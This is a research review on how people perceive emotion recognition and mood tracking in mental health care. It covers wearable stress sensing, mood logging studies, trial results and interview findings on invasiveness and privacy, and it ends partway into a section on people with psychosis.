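# How users perceive emotion recognition in mental health tracking: invasiveness, autonomy and the sensitivity of emotion data

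## How emotion recognition is used to track mental health

Emotion recognition, or emotion AI, is software that infers a person's emotional state from data such as their face, voice, text, body signals or behaviour. It grew out of affective computing, the study of systems that recognise, interpret or simulate human feelings. The field takes its name from computer scientist Rosalind Picard's work in 1997. *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026) traces the technology's spread into hiring, schools, shops, border control and hospitals. In mental health, it is used in watches that flag stress, software that screens voices for depression, and chatbots that scan conversations for signs of suicidal thinking.

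Researchers have asked users, patients and the wider public what they think of emotion recognition in mental health tracking. The answers are hard to interpret without knowing what kind of tracking people had in mind. Logging your own mood, having a device infer it, and having a system infer an illness or a crisis are quite different experiences, even though one app may offer all three.

### Logging, sensing and screening

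Mood logging is active tracking, in which the person enters a mood rating, a diary note or a questionnaire answer and the software stores it without inferring anything. According to Apple, someone recording a "state of mind" on an Apple Watch chooses between a momentary emotion and a mood for the whole day, then turns the crown to indicate the feeling. They can then pick words for the feeling and for whatever is affecting it most.

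A phone or wearable that infers mood uses passive sensing, which means it collects data in the background without the person entering anything. Its output, such as "stressed", is an emotion inference whether or not it is correct.

Systems that infer an illness or a crisis produce more serious outputs, such as "likely depressed" or "may be at risk of self-harm". These usually call for someone else to respond, perhaps a clinician, a parent or a friend. They may also concern a person who never chose the software. Karizat, Vinson and colleagues, in *Patent Applications as Glimpses into the Sociotechnical Imaginary*, use the term "data subject" for anyone whose data a system collects in order to detect or monitor emotion. "User" would often be wrong because, for example, the user of a voice-screening tool is the clinician, while the data subject is the patient on the phone.

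Some products fall between these categories. The iPhone's Health app includes two standard questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, and converts the answers into a risk level. Apple's *Understand and use Mental Health Assessments in the Health app* warns that the result is not a diagnosis and that no medical professional will follow up. The output concerns illness, but the assessment doesn't use emotion recognition, because the person knowingly answers every question and the scoring follows published guidelines.

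### How a watch arrives at "stress"

Google's Body Response feature, which runs on Fitbit Sense watches and the Pixel Watch, shows how an inference is made. The watch first gathers input data on heart rate, skin temperature and electrodermal activity, meaning tiny changes in sweat that alter the electrical properties of the skin. Software then computes features from these data, such as heart rate variability (how much the interval between beats fluctuates), and compares them with the wearer's baseline, which it refines over the first month of wear. The model is designed to detect sudden departures from that baseline, such as a rising heart rate together with falling skin temperature.

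Google's *How we trained Fitbit’s Body Response feature to detect stress* describes a laboratory session in which volunteers did a mock interview for a "dream job" and a surprise maths test in front of three judges. The engineers trained the algorithm on the bodily signals from that session. They then asked people to wear prototype watches for a week of ordinary life and log their stress at various times, and verified that the algorithm could identify the logged periods. The account gives no error rate for either stage.

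About ten minutes after the watch detects a bodily response, the wearer gets an alert with an invitation to reflect and log a mood. The app plots the response and the logged mood on one timeline, and offers a breathing exercise or suggests a walk.

At this point the watch has detected arousal, a surge in the "fight or flight" system. A first date can produce the same signals as a bad meeting. Google also lists standing up quickly, eating, caffeine and the onset of illness as possible triggers, and says the feature does not track how stressed people feel overall. The software switches off during exercise because exercise produces these signals too. The wearer has to say whether the surge was dread or delight, so the mood log is part of the measurement as well as a record of it.

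Other developers use self-reports from the start. Oura, which makes a sensor ring, developed its Cumulative Stress feature with the University of Southern Denmark. They enrolled 151 volunteers who had scored either very high or very low on stress surveys. The volunteers wore the ring for several months and filled in one questionnaire on burnout and one on perceived stress each month. The developers then searched the ring data for differences between the two groups and settled on five contributors: broken sleep, night-time heart signals, small movements during sleep, skin temperature, and the effect of physical activity on recovery. Recruiting only people with extreme scores gave them clearly distinct groups to train on, although most wearers presumably fall somewhere in between.

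Oura calls the resulting score "objective". The sensor readings are objective, but the meaning of the score still comes from questionnaires. When the company checked the feature on more than 8,000 volunteers, its headline result was that 82% of scores agreed with the volunteers' own answers to the burnout questionnaire.

Prégent points out that emotion recognition has no "ground truth", the computing term for facts against which a prediction can be checked. Someone can check whether a photograph contains a dog by looking at it, but nobody can look at an emotion in that way. Developers instead use the judgement of trained annotators, the person's own report, or a proxy such as how long someone keeps watching a film. An inference therefore counts as "correct" if it matches the chosen substitute.

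Once a system has labelled an emotion, a company can show, store, share or act on that label, and practices vary widely. Apple processes its mood and questionnaire data on the device and lets people share a summary with family while keeping their written notes and individual answers private. Many research systems go on to intervene. *From Regulation to Support* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that built technologies for intervening in emotions in care settings, and found that most aimed to dampen negative feelings and encourage positive ones. Both the inferred emotion and the input data count as emotion data, because anyone who holds a heart-rate trace can later run a new model on it to infer emotions.

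### Faces, voices, text and phone behaviour

The same steps apply to other kinds of input. Face-reading software locates key points on the face, measures how much the distances between them differ from those in a neutral expression, and matches the pattern to an emotion. For years, developers trained it on still photographs, many of people acting out an emotion on request.

Voice software mainly analyses how a person speaks. Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a tool that analyses 20 seconds of sound for shifts in tone, energy and rhythm. It runs in the background of a call, unseen by the patient, and sends a cue to the clinician. Here too, the software is measured against a questionnaire. The American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* cites a study of nearly 15,000 adults in which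 an algorithm had to detect depression, defined as a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, from 25 seconds of speech.

Text systems analyse what people type in social media posts, customer-service exchanges or conversations with a chatbot. Other systems analyse how people use their devices, such as how often they open an app, how they move a mouse or how they press the keys. Researchers use the term digital phenotyping for estimating a person's mental state or illness from personal device data, gathered mostly by passive sensing. The method usually also needs some active tracking, in which people answer short questions during the day to provide labels for the model.

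Newer systems combine several inputs, and many rely on deep learning, in which the network learns which features are relevant. Prégent expects this to improve performance. It also makes it harder for data subjects to find out why the system produced a label, or to contest that label.

### Products in use in 2026

Stress scores are now a standard feature of consumer wearables. *AnnoSense* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lists stress or well-being tracking from Apple, Samsung, Fitbit, Garmin and Oura, and notes that current systems do not capture emotions beyond stress. On May 19, 2026, the Fitbit app became Google Health, and Google replaced its numerical stress score with a "Resilience" rating of Optimal, Balanced or Low. Google also removed the graphs of users' past stress checks. It gave users until July 15 to download data from the removed features, then deleted it.

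Mood journals, such as Apple's State of Mind and the How We Feel app, rely on active tracking. In How We Feel, users record their own check-ins. According to the app's *Backed Up, Tuned In*, Android users can back up their entries to their own Google Drive account or download them as a spreadsheet.

Voice screening has had a harder time commercially. Kintsugi has shut down. Its founder, Chang, announced the closure in an undated letter, *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*, and a February 14 post by the consultancy Innolitics, *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), describes it as having just happened. Kintsugi released its core work as open source, so others can still build on the technique. Canary Speech still markets a similar product, including "ambient listening" in clinics, which it claims can detect conditions "before observable symptoms".

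Specialist therapy chatbots have been closing, while general-purpose chatbots have taken on detecting distress. Woebot, a mental health chatbot launched in 2017, was due to retire on June 30, 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Users could download their conversations until that day, and the company promised to anonymise all account data after July 31. The case of Yara AI, a therapy platform, followed in November 2025. Its co-founder Joe Braidwood closed it after deciding that it was too dangerous, according to Lazzaro's *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (2025).

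OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in May that adults could nominate someone for the company to notify if the user appeared to be at serious risk of self-harm. Automated monitoring flags the conversation, trained staff review it, and the contact then receives a brief notice without a transcript. Parents could already receive alerts about a teenager's linked account. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Many of them presumably opened it for some other purpose, unlike people who downloaded Woebot.

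### Two theories of emotion

Psychologists have long disagreed about what an emotion is. Paul Ekman argued that people everywhere share a small set of basic emotions, usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and that each has its own facial expression. This model suited engineers because it gave them a short list of labels and a visible sign for each. Karizat and colleagues report that most emotion AI systems use it, often in a cruder version than Ekman's own, which allowed for social rules about which emotions people show. Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that the brain constructs each emotion by interpreting bodily sensations in the light of past experience, culture and the situation. A pounding heart may therefore become fear or excitement, depending on where the person is and what they have learned to call it. One of Barrett's illustrations is a close-up of Serena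 Williams, who seems to be screaming in terror but has just won the 2008 US Open. Barrett and co-authors reviewed the research on faces in 2019 and found no evidence of a one-to-one match between expressions and emotions.

Instead of naming emotions, many systems rate people on scales, typically arousal (from calm to excited) and valence (from unpleasant to pleasant). Body Response in effect measures only arousal. The dispute between Ekman and Barrett matters for how people judge the technology. If Ekman is right, a wrong reading is a technical fault that better sensors and more data could fix, but on Barrett's view, a system that lacks the person's history and circumstances is missing part of what makes the emotion what it is. A user who complains that a watch "doesn't know me" would then have identified a real limitation.

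### How researchers study perceptions

In interviews, participants can explain why they hold a view, such as why a depression alert would be welcome from a therapist but frightening from an employer. They can also raise worries that the researcher had not thought of. Interview studies usually include a few dozen people at most, which is too few to show how common a view is in the population.

In scenario surveys, researchers describe a hypothetical system to hundreds or thousands of people and ask them to rate their comfort with it. With a good sample, the results show how common each view is. Researchers may also vary details such as who receives the inference or what it is for, and randomly assigning the descriptions can show which detail changed the answers. But respondents are rating a written description, and if it says or implies that the system works well, they will answer as if it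 does.

Unlike either of these, studies of people who have used a system can show whether alerts become irritating, whether anyone acts on them and whether unease fades after a month. Their weakness is selection bias, since people who found the idea repellent never bought the watch and those who came to dislike it may have stopped wearing it. Who runs the study matters as well. Campellone, Flom and colleagues, who all worked for the developer Woebot Health, report a randomised trial of its mental health chatbot in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*.

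Much of the research on emotion recognition in mental health consists of US interviews and surveys about systems the participants had never used, and one group at the University of Michigan did a good deal of it. These studies can catch objections before a product exists, and they include people who would refuse to take part in a trial. But they are evidence only of what people expect. Someone who calls an imagined mood detector creepy might stop noticing a real one within a week, or might come to hate it after its first mistaken alert to a relative. The same group's patent study is even further from actual use. Karizat and colleagues analysed 58 US patent applications for monitoring emotions or mental health. The applications describe what inventors hope to build, but an applicant need not show that the invention works, and it may never reach anyone.

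Some studies mix reports of experience with predictions. Singh and colleagues, for instance, drew on both users and non-users of tracking tools. The same participants can also provide both kinds of evidence. NPR describes focus groups that the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and colleagues held in 2026 with members of peer support groups for people who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived a suicide attempt. Participants could speak from experience about their use of chatbots. But when they said it would help to name a trusted contact in advance, while thinking clearly, they were predicting how they would feel about an alert that most of them had probably never triggered.

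## What people report about recording their own moods

People who keep a mood journal choose what to write and are the first to read it. If even they feel uneasy about recording their moods, surveillance by others cannot be the only reason people object to emotion recognition. Mood logging is an imperfect test of this, because many of the people researchers interviewed were logging for a clinic or a study and knew that someone else might read their entries. Still, much of what they disliked had nothing to do with whether anyone else would see what they wrote.

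### Early signs of reluctance

In a 2017 study of students' mental health, Kelley and colleagues found that motivation was a major obstacle to self-tracking. According to Singh and colleagues' summary of the work, one reason was fear of recording negative emotions.

The reluctance extends beyond mental health. *Smartphones in mental health* (Bauer, Glenn and colleagues, 2020) reports that many people with chronic medical illnesses refuse to monitor themselves because they find it annoying, depressing or a burden, or would rather forget that they are ill. It also cites a review of digital self-help programmes for depression and anxiety, in which between 0.5% and 28.6% of users were still active after six weeks. But people abandon most apps quickly, so these figures can't show how many left because the tracking upset them.

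Paper records can cause the same reaction. *The User Experience of Ambulatory Assessment and Mood Monitoring in Bipolar Disorder* (Astill Wright, Majid and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the Life Chart Method, in which people with bipolar disorder regularly write down how they feel. Six of the 14 participants said that being confronted with their limitations made them feel worse and more resistant to the method. One of them worried about becoming fixated on the depression: "By knowing about it and listening to it, it only feels worse!"

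### What people get out of a mood record

The bipolar review covers 20 studies with 2,365 participants, and nearly all the studies examined real use. A companion review, *The user experience of ambulatory assessment and mood monitoring in depression* (Astill Wright, Majid and colleagues, 2025), covers 14 studies with 457 participants. In seven of those studies, participants did three to twelve months of tracking. In most of the others, they gave their views on a tool they had to imagine. The same group at the University of Nottingham wrote both reviews from one literature search, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

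For people with bipolar disorder, the main benefit was insight. They noticed what tended to trigger mood changes, learned their early warning signs and acted on them, for instance by cutting back commitments, protecting their sleep or talking to a doctor about medication. In one study, more than half of the participants changed their behaviour while tracking, mostly by exercising more. One said they were now more likely to walk to the pub at the end of the day than to drive.

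A record also makes up for poor memory. One participant in the depression studies liked the idea of showing medical staff a graph instead of trying to recall a bad week from a fortnight earlier. Clinicians also liked that they could spend less of an appointment reconstructing the recent past. Some participants found that logging made them notice pleasant things they would normally take for granted.

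Tracking may also help people name their feelings. A psychologist in Singh and colleagues' focus groups said that people tend to recognise only four or five basic emotions and lack words for the rest, which is why therapists teach emotional vocabulary. Singh and colleagues cite Bowie-DaBreo and colleagues' 2022 analysis of user reviews of depression apps, in which users credited the apps with improving their emotional awareness.

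Many participants in the depression studies found that the record only confirmed what they already knew. Some were reassured by this, while others lost interest. A graph is useful in an appointment only if the clinician wants to see it. One participant had expected a neurologist to find the data relevant, but the neurologist "wasn't particularly interested".

### What makes recording unpleasant

Eleven of the 14 depression studies reported on negative psychological effects, and all 11 included people who felt that tracking had confronted them with a worsening mood or anxiety. In the bipolar review, participants in seven studies said that tracking made their mood or anxiety worse. A study is counted even if only one participant reported such an experience, so these figures show that the experience occurs in many settings but not how many users have it.

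Some people with depression took a falling line on a graph as a warning of relapse and feared that worrying about a relapse would cause one. Others skipped the questions when they felt low, then felt guilty about it. One participant found it demotivating to wake each morning to a report of poor sleep. In both reviews, a few people described tracking that became obsessive.

Questionnaire scores caused another problem. One participant would answer a questionnaire in a fairly good mood and get a result indicating a much worse one. They said this "would make me doubt my ability to assess my inner state", which then lowered their mood. The software had only added up their own answers, but they still seemed to trust the total more than how they felt.

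Many participants thought the questions didn't capture what they felt. "The answers are very closed," one said. Some people with bipolar disorder struggled to reduce their feelings to a number, and a few who had entered the same rating for long periods began to doubt that the tool could distinguish between moods.

Recording moods takes effort, and people may do it less over time. In a trial of Livewell, a self-management app for bipolar disorder, participants completed 78% of daily check-ins in the first week and 47% in the sixteenth. *Recommendations for Research and Clinical Implementation of Ambulatory Assessment* (Astill Wright, Rawsthorne and colleagues, 2026), which draws together the group's seven reviews, puts overall adherence at 64%. The missing entries are unlikely to be random. One person with depression said that on days when they could not get out of bed to brush their teeth,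 filling in a questionnaire was "nigh on impossible". People with bipolar disorder often saw no need to log during mania, and little urgency when they were well. Emotion recognition trained on such self-reports may therefore have the fewest examples from the days when people are most unwell.

People had mixed views on letting others see their mood records. One participant said that a dashboard for clinicians would feel like "Big Brother". Some people with bipolar disorder feared that mental health services would misread their data and admit them to hospital against their will. A participant with depression worried that friends would see a run of low scores and wrongly assume the participant was suicidal. Another found it "nice" to know that somebody was monitoring them, and some wanted the option of reaching a clinician through the app at any hour. Across the group's reviews, people with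 depression were keener to have tracking built into their care, while those with bipolar disorder more often wanted to keep it outside the mental health system.

### What it would take to label emotions every day

Singh and colleagues studied mood recording as a source of labels for training emotion recognition. The researchers, most of them at IIIT-Delhi in India, surveyed 75 adults, interviewed 32 members of the public and ran three focus groups with 12 mental health professionals. They used the results to write AnnoSense, a framework of 15 guidelines for collecting emotion data, and 25 emotion AI specialists then reviewed it.

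The participants were mostly young, educated and comfortable with technology. Survey respondents were 25 years old on average, and half of the interviewees had used a mood or stress tracker or taken part in a study that collected emotion data. Only two interviewees had a mental health diagnosis. Even in this group, 47 of the 75 survey respondents did not want to label their emotions daily. Twenty-seven found daily labelling difficult or very difficult, and 19 found it easy or very easy.

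Their reasons included lack of time, worry about overthinking, and emotional privacy, meaning control over who knows one's emotions. Stigma was another. One participant said, "Why should we track emotions? It is for people with mental disorders." Researchers had told the interviewees that labelling often serves research or technology as well as self-reflection, so some of the reluctance may be about supplying data. People might feel differently about a private journal.

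Interviewees said that recording slight negative feelings could feed overthinking, whereas recording positive ones encouraged gratitude. The survey respondents who answered, however, were if anything more willing to record negative emotions. Asked whether they would record a negative emotion while going through it, 25 people said yes and 14 said no. For a positive emotion, 21 said yes and 20 said no. Nearly half of the sample left each question blank, though, and people who dread recording a bad day may well be among those who didn't answer.

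Fifty-two respondents said they could easily identify a strong emotion, but 44% of the sample reported difficulty telling similar emotions apart, such as sadness and disappointment. Anger was the emotion most often named as easy to identify, and also the one most often named as hard. Participants thought rating scales were fine for ordinary days, but in extreme moments they wanted to write about what had happened. A few would rather have shared a song or a photo of their surroundings.

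When asked what helps them identify an emotion, respondents most often chose its intensity (53 mentions) and the situation that triggered it (51). This fits Barrett's context-based theory of emotion, but Singh and colleagues had defined emotion using that theory before they began, which may have influenced their questions.

Participants preferred to keep their emotions to themselves or share them only with people they trusted, such as relatives or mental health professionals. One would share a journal with others only "if I am in real distress". A psychiatrist in the focus groups wanted researchers to explain early on how they store the data, who has access and what third parties do with it.

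The table shows the guidelines that follow most directly from these findings.

| What participants or professionals said | Guidelines that respond to it |
|---|---|
| People vary in how well they can name emotions | Practise labelling with participants beforehand (G4) and build a profile of each person's emotional vocabulary and history (G5) |
| Prompts interrupt work, and daily labelling is too much for many | Let people adjust the frequency (G7) and time prompts to their schedule and state (G8) |
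| Scales do not suit intense or mixed feelings | Offer text, audio and images as well as scales, and allow several emotions at once (G9) |
| A single source is unreliable, especially for people with mental disorders | Add reports from relatives or clinicians and other data streams, with the participant choosing which (G10) |
| Recording bad feelings can cause overthinking, and people want to learn from their data | Give supportive feedback, prompt reflection on positive events and provide access to help (G11) |
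| Emotions are private | Explain privacy measures before asking for consent (G2), store data securely and let people request review or deletion (G12) |
| A label without context loses much of its meaning | Combine ratings with descriptions and personal circumstances (G14) |

The other five guidelines mostly deal with running a study, from selecting participants to publishing the limits of the data.

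Some of these guidelines conflict with each other. To get better labels, G5 calls for details of past trauma and family dynamics, and G10 adds location, phone use and social media activity. This is a lot of personal information to request from people who had just said they would rather keep their feelings private. G12 lets them request a review of their data but recommends that researchers give them an overview instead of the raw records, partly to prevent misinterpretation.

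None of the 25 specialists, nearly all of them researchers in the field, rated any guideline "poor" for clarity, usefulness or adaptability, though adaptability received somewhat more middling scores. Their approval suggests that the people who would apply the guidelines understand them and think them practical. Singh and colleagues did not test whether the guidelines produce better data, or ask the original participants whether they would accept a study run this way.

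The findings may not carry over to other countries. Many of Singh and colleagues' participants preferred pen and paper, sport or a talk with friends to a digital tool. *Exploring Plural Perspectives in Self-Tracking Technologies* (Shalawadi, van Koningsbruggen and Jensen, 2024) reports on users of self-tracking devices in general. Participants from Mexico, South Africa and India trusted their trackers less than those from Britain, Germany, Ireland and the United States did, and preferred to combine digital with paper methods. But in the trust survey the first group averaged 25 years old and the second 37, so age could explain some of the difference.

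### Does tracking make mood worse?

Interviews can show that people feel worse while tracking their moods, but mood disorders fluctuate, so some of these people would have felt worse anyway. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* (Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 77 studies in which people with depression or bipolar disorder tracked their symptoms for at least three months. Pooling the available reports, it estimates that mood worsened in about 2% of participants and that about 4% experienced burden or stress.

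Both figures could be too low. Only 15 of the 77 studies reported any adverse events, and those relied on dropout counts, which miss anyone who felt worse but stayed in the study. The review also could not separate the effects of tracking from the course of the illness.

Randomised trials deal with that problem by comparing people who track their moods with similar people who don't. In *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions*, Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues (2026) found eight suitable trials with 1,230 participants. They reported the results as standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. A negative number means fewer symptoms in the tracking group, and by convention 0.2 counts as a small effect.

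| Symptoms | People in the analysis | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mania, in bipolar disorder | 873 | −0.16 | −0.34 to 0.01 |
| Depression, in bipolar disorder | 873 | −0.08 | −0.31 to 0.15 |
| Unipolar depression, at 6 months | 268 | −0.21 | −0.54 to 0.12 |
| Unipolar depression, at 12 months | 262 | −0.25 | −0.49 to 0.00 |

All four estimates are in the direction of benefit, but every interval includes or touches zero. The intervals also give a rough upper limit for average harm, which for depression in bipolar disorder is a small worsening of about 0.15. Results on that measure varied considerably between trials, so the average may combine some programmes that helped with others that did harm.

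The Danish MONARCA trials are the main reason to suspect harm. For the first trial, researchers recruited 78 patients with bipolar disorder at a Copenhagen clinic, according to *Associations between the cortisol awakening response and patient-evaluated stress and mood instability*. Everyone used a smartphone for six months, but only half had the monitoring app. *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions*, the protocol for a later trial by the same group, reports that the app had no overall effect in the main analyses. Secondary analyses suggested that it reduced manic symptoms but might prolong depressive ones.

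The second trial had 129 participants and lasted nine months. Each day, an alarm sounded at a time the patients had chosen, and they rated their mood from −3 to +3, along with sleep, stress, irritability and several other items (*Differences in mood instability in patients with bipolar disorder*). *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2019) again found no overall effect. In sub-analyses, the tracking group had a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic ones. This group also reported a better quality of life and less stress.

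Secondary analyses often produce chance findings, and the trend towards worse depressive symptoms was not statistically significant in either trial. But the same difference between depression and mania appeared in both, and it matches what people say in interviews about dwelling on low mood. Commercial interest is unlikely to explain the findings, because Faurholt-Jepsen, Vinberg and colleagues (2014), in *Daily electronic monitoring of subjective and objective measures of illness activity*, list Monsenso, the company behind the system, among their affiliations, which would if anything have given them a reason to hope for better results. A newer trial of smartphone monitoring with clinical feedback, *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback* (2026), in which participants knew which group they were in, found neither positive nor negative effects on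 its primary or secondary outcomes.

Two trials in unipolar depression had more encouraging results. In one, patients answered automated phone calls about their symptoms, and after six months their scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire improved by 2.5 points relative to the control group. In the other, users of the eCare for Moods website had fewer depressive symptoms after two years, and one more person stayed in recovery for every eight who used it.

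Neither result can be credited to tracking alone, because the website also offered therapy exercises and messages from a care manager, and the phone service gave self-management advice. In the MONARCA trials, a nurse reviewed the data and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse, which could have hidden harm from the tracking or produced some of the benefit. Astill Wright and colleagues found no trial that compared basic mood logging with no logging, and no trial of the more intensive method in which a phone prompts people several times a day.

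Some users say that tracking helps them, but trials mostly show no change in symptoms. Astill Wright and colleagues suggest in their 2026 synthesis that tracking may help indirectly, by letting people make better sense of their illness and feel more able to act, even if their symptom scores stay the same. Users may also credit tracking with improvements that would have come anyway, especially if they started it during a bad spell.

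Some people may be more vulnerable than the averages suggest. In their analysis of the trials, Astill Wright and colleagues speculate that tracking could be most harmful to people who cope with depression by suppressing it and have no other strategy. In Singh and colleagues' survey, 34 of 75 respondents either did nothing about their emotions or relied on suppression and avoidance, such as video games and social media. Most of them probably had no mood disorder, but people who cope this way are presumably among the least likely to volunteer for a mood-tracking trial.

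## Why emotion recognition feels invasive or frightening

People who keep a mood journal decide what goes into it. Software that infers their mood from their voice, face or phone use takes that decision away, and many people call it invasive before they consider what anyone might do with the result.

Something is invasive when it enters a part of life that a person regards as theirs to share or keep private. Invasiveness differs from inconvenience, such as an app draining the battery or interrupting dinner. It also differs from data insecurity, the worry that a hacker or careless employee will expose the records, and from fear of misuse, the worry that someone will use the knowledge harmfully, for example an insurer charging more to a person it takes to be depressed. A worried sister who reads your diary, tells nobody and locks it away again has invaded your privacy without causing any of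 these other problems.

In practice, people mix these complaints. In *Using Mobile Phone Sensor Technology for Mental Health Research*, Boonstra, Nicholas and colleagues (2018) asked 32 Australian volunteers to run an app that recorded their location and nearby Bluetooth devices for four weeks. One volunteer was content with the location tracking at first but became uncomfortable because the battery was running down and the purpose was unclear. Another called location tracking an invasion of privacy but saw "no privacy issues" in the Bluetooth scans, although the researchers used them to estimate how many people were near each volunteer and how many of those people were familiar. How invasive tracking feels depends partly on what people realise their data can reveal.

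### What 13 social media users said

Andalibi and Buss (2020) interviewed 13 adults in the US for *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* and reported that many found emotion recognition "invasive and scary". The researchers posted a screening survey on their own social media accounts and on Craigslist in Detroit and Houston. From 100 responses, they approached 20 people, looking for those who had posted online about both good and bad experiences in the past year, and 13 followed up. Nine were women and one was a man. They were aged 20 to 58, and all but one had been to college.

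The interviews lasted 106 minutes on average. Each participant recalled a real event, such as a new job or the end of a relationship, and imagined that the site where they had posted about it had used their data to compute their emotional state. Participants were therefore reacting to an imagined scenario unrelated to health care.

One participant compared emotion data to a therapist's notes, which hold things said "between you and her". The comparison is about keeping feelings within one relationship rather than secret from everyone, since patients willingly tell therapists painful things. Another participant imagined finding out afterwards that a site had been detecting her emotions, and likened it to having a camera in the house, as if "spies or something are watching you".

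The only man in the study objected to the lack of consent: "No one gave the permission. I certainly didn't." Another participant disliked the thought of a site "trying to understand you like a person" because they had no control over it. Andalibi and Buss compare this with ordinary conversation, where people can notice and correct a misunderstanding. This is harder with an unseen audience online, and harder still with an algorithm.

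Some of the fear was about exposure. "It scares me that we're so easily read," said one woman with depression. Another participant thought of *1984* and wondered who was trying to control the population. Others doubted that a computer could understand emotions at all, since people often can't understand their own. These reactions conflict, because software that cannot read emotions cannot expose them. Still, either possibility could make someone uneasy, since the software might reveal too much about them or attribute feelings to them that they never had.

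Four of the 13 participants were not much troubled. One pointed out that people make assumptions about each other all the time, though she still wanted to know how the software reached its conclusions. Another said she didn't post anything "too crazy and radical". She had also made the camera comparison, but that was when she imagined discovering the detection later, so she may have objected more to the concealment than to the inference. Other participants also kept their posts vague or uncontroversial but were still uncomfortable.

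### Detecting a mood and predicting one

Participants distinguished between software that detects how someone feels now and software that predicts how they will feel later, and several found prediction worse. One said she "would be fine" with detection but not with a forecast of her future feelings. Another found it "kind of weird" for a site to predict how she would feel next, as opposed to seeing how she felt at that moment. Engineers often call both kinds of output "predictions".

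The objection to forecasting was partly disbelief. One woman said that half the time even she couldn't tell how she was going to feel. She also said that she was in control of her emotions and decisions, so "who are you to tell me what I will or won't feel tomorrow". That complaint would apply even to a perfect forecast. Forecasts are also harder to dispute than labels of current emotion, because people can say that they are not sad now but have no evidence yet of how they will feel next week.

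The woman who was afraid of being easily read, however, was not particularly bothered by prediction itself. It would bother her "a lot" if the forecast reached somebody with direct power over her who then treated her according to it. The same person can therefore fear detection because it makes her easy to read and fear prediction because it could be misused.

### Four explanations and three hard cases

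These remarks suggest four possible reasons why emotion recognition feels invasive. People may object because nobody asked for their consent, because the system learns something they did not choose to tell, because they cannot correct it, or because they do not know what it is for. In the scenario, all four were often true at once, so the interviews alone cannot show which matters. Cases where only some apply are more informative.

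Someone learning how you feel without your consent is not enough to make the experience feel invasive. A friend may notice that you are low even when you are trying to hide it, yet most people would not call the friend invasive, and many would be touched. Unlike with software, you can answer the friend back ("I'm only tired") and can usually tell why they are asking. How the friend found out also matters. Seeing your face across a table is different from counting your text messages for a month, even if both lead to the same conclusion.

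*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) supports this last point. In the study, people saw what a language model had inferred about them from their earlier conversations with a chatbot. Inferences felt creepy when they were both intrusive and surprising, and people then objected less to what the system knew than to how it could have known. Comfort ratings averaged 3.17 for intrusive inferences that people had expected, about 1.4 points higher than for intrusive ones that surprised them, though only 12 cases were in the expected group. One woman reacted to the inference that she might be socially isolated with "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not think the inference was wrong, so the chance to correct it would not have helped her and cannot be the whole explanation either.

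If emotion recognition is invasive only when somebody else learns something, it should not feel invasive when the inference never leaves the phone and the owner has switched the feature on, knows what it is for and can ignore the result. Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse*. They interviewed 58 people with psychosis in the UK about an imagined system of phone and watch sensors, and for most of them the core problem was that other people, especially clinicians, could see the data.

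But keeping the data private did not answer every objection. One participant in that study saw no need for software to connect activities with emotions, because the explanation "could be done by me". Another wore a Fitbit only for exercise, to avoid "some sort of micromanaging thing". Both were protecting their own role in making sense of their lives. Whether this counts as invasion depends partly on how the word is defined, but the discomfort is closer to seeing a falling line on a mood graph than to being watched.

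People can object to emotion recognition even when it uses posts they chose to publish. All 13 of Andalibi and Buss's participants had posted about personal experiences, and most objected. One accepted that a site had to keep their data on a server, but not that it should be "actively reading it" to work out how they would feel. This fits fairly well with the idea that people object when others learn things they did not choose to reveal. Someone who posts a black-and-white photograph has chosen to share the photograph, but not to have software infer depression from it. The explanation works less well for a post that says "I'm miserable", because the emotion is already stated. The software still turns a remark to friends into a stored label, though. One participant worried that a machine would create an "emotion of record" that would outlive them, even though they had expressed nothing.

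Contextual integrity, the theory that privacy is violated when information flows against the norms of the setting it came from, fits all three cases. Friends are supposed to notice each other's moods, an inference that stays on a phone is not shared with anyone, and people do not write posts so that a platform can mine them for signs of illness. The theory is less helpful for explaining why people hold these norms or disagree about them. For example, the participant who saw assumption-making as a normal part of society was in effect judging the platform by the norm for friends.

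Boonstra and colleagues' volunteers became more uncomfortable when they could not see why the app wanted their data. *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps* (2026) similarly reports that advice an app does not explain can feel intrusive or manipulative, particularly on sensitive topics. But some people object even when the purpose is good. One of Andalibi and Buss's participants said, "Good or bad it's still an invasion of privacy," and another would feel negative even about an innocent use because it was unnecessary.

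Of the four explanations, unchosen knowledge fits the cases best, if "unchosen" covers how something is learned about a person as well as what is learned. Secrecy, an unclear purpose and the lack of any way to reply seem to make the feeling worse. This judgement rests on a handful of interviews, and the participants may have had different concerns, with one person minding most about permission and another about being misunderstood. A scenario survey that changed one of these features at a time could separate their effects.

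### What people with psychosis said

People with a serious mental illness have more to gain from being monitored than the average social media user, and sometimes more to lose. Eisner and colleagues recruited 58 participants through mental health services in six areas of the UK. In interviews that typically lasted 43 minutes, the researchers described a system that would combine questionnaires with data from phones and wearables to warn of a relapse. The team is developing such a system, but no participant had used it. Their paper covers views on the sensing, and they report views on the forecasting algorithm separately in *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*. The figures below therefore barely cover how people feel about having a relapse predicted.

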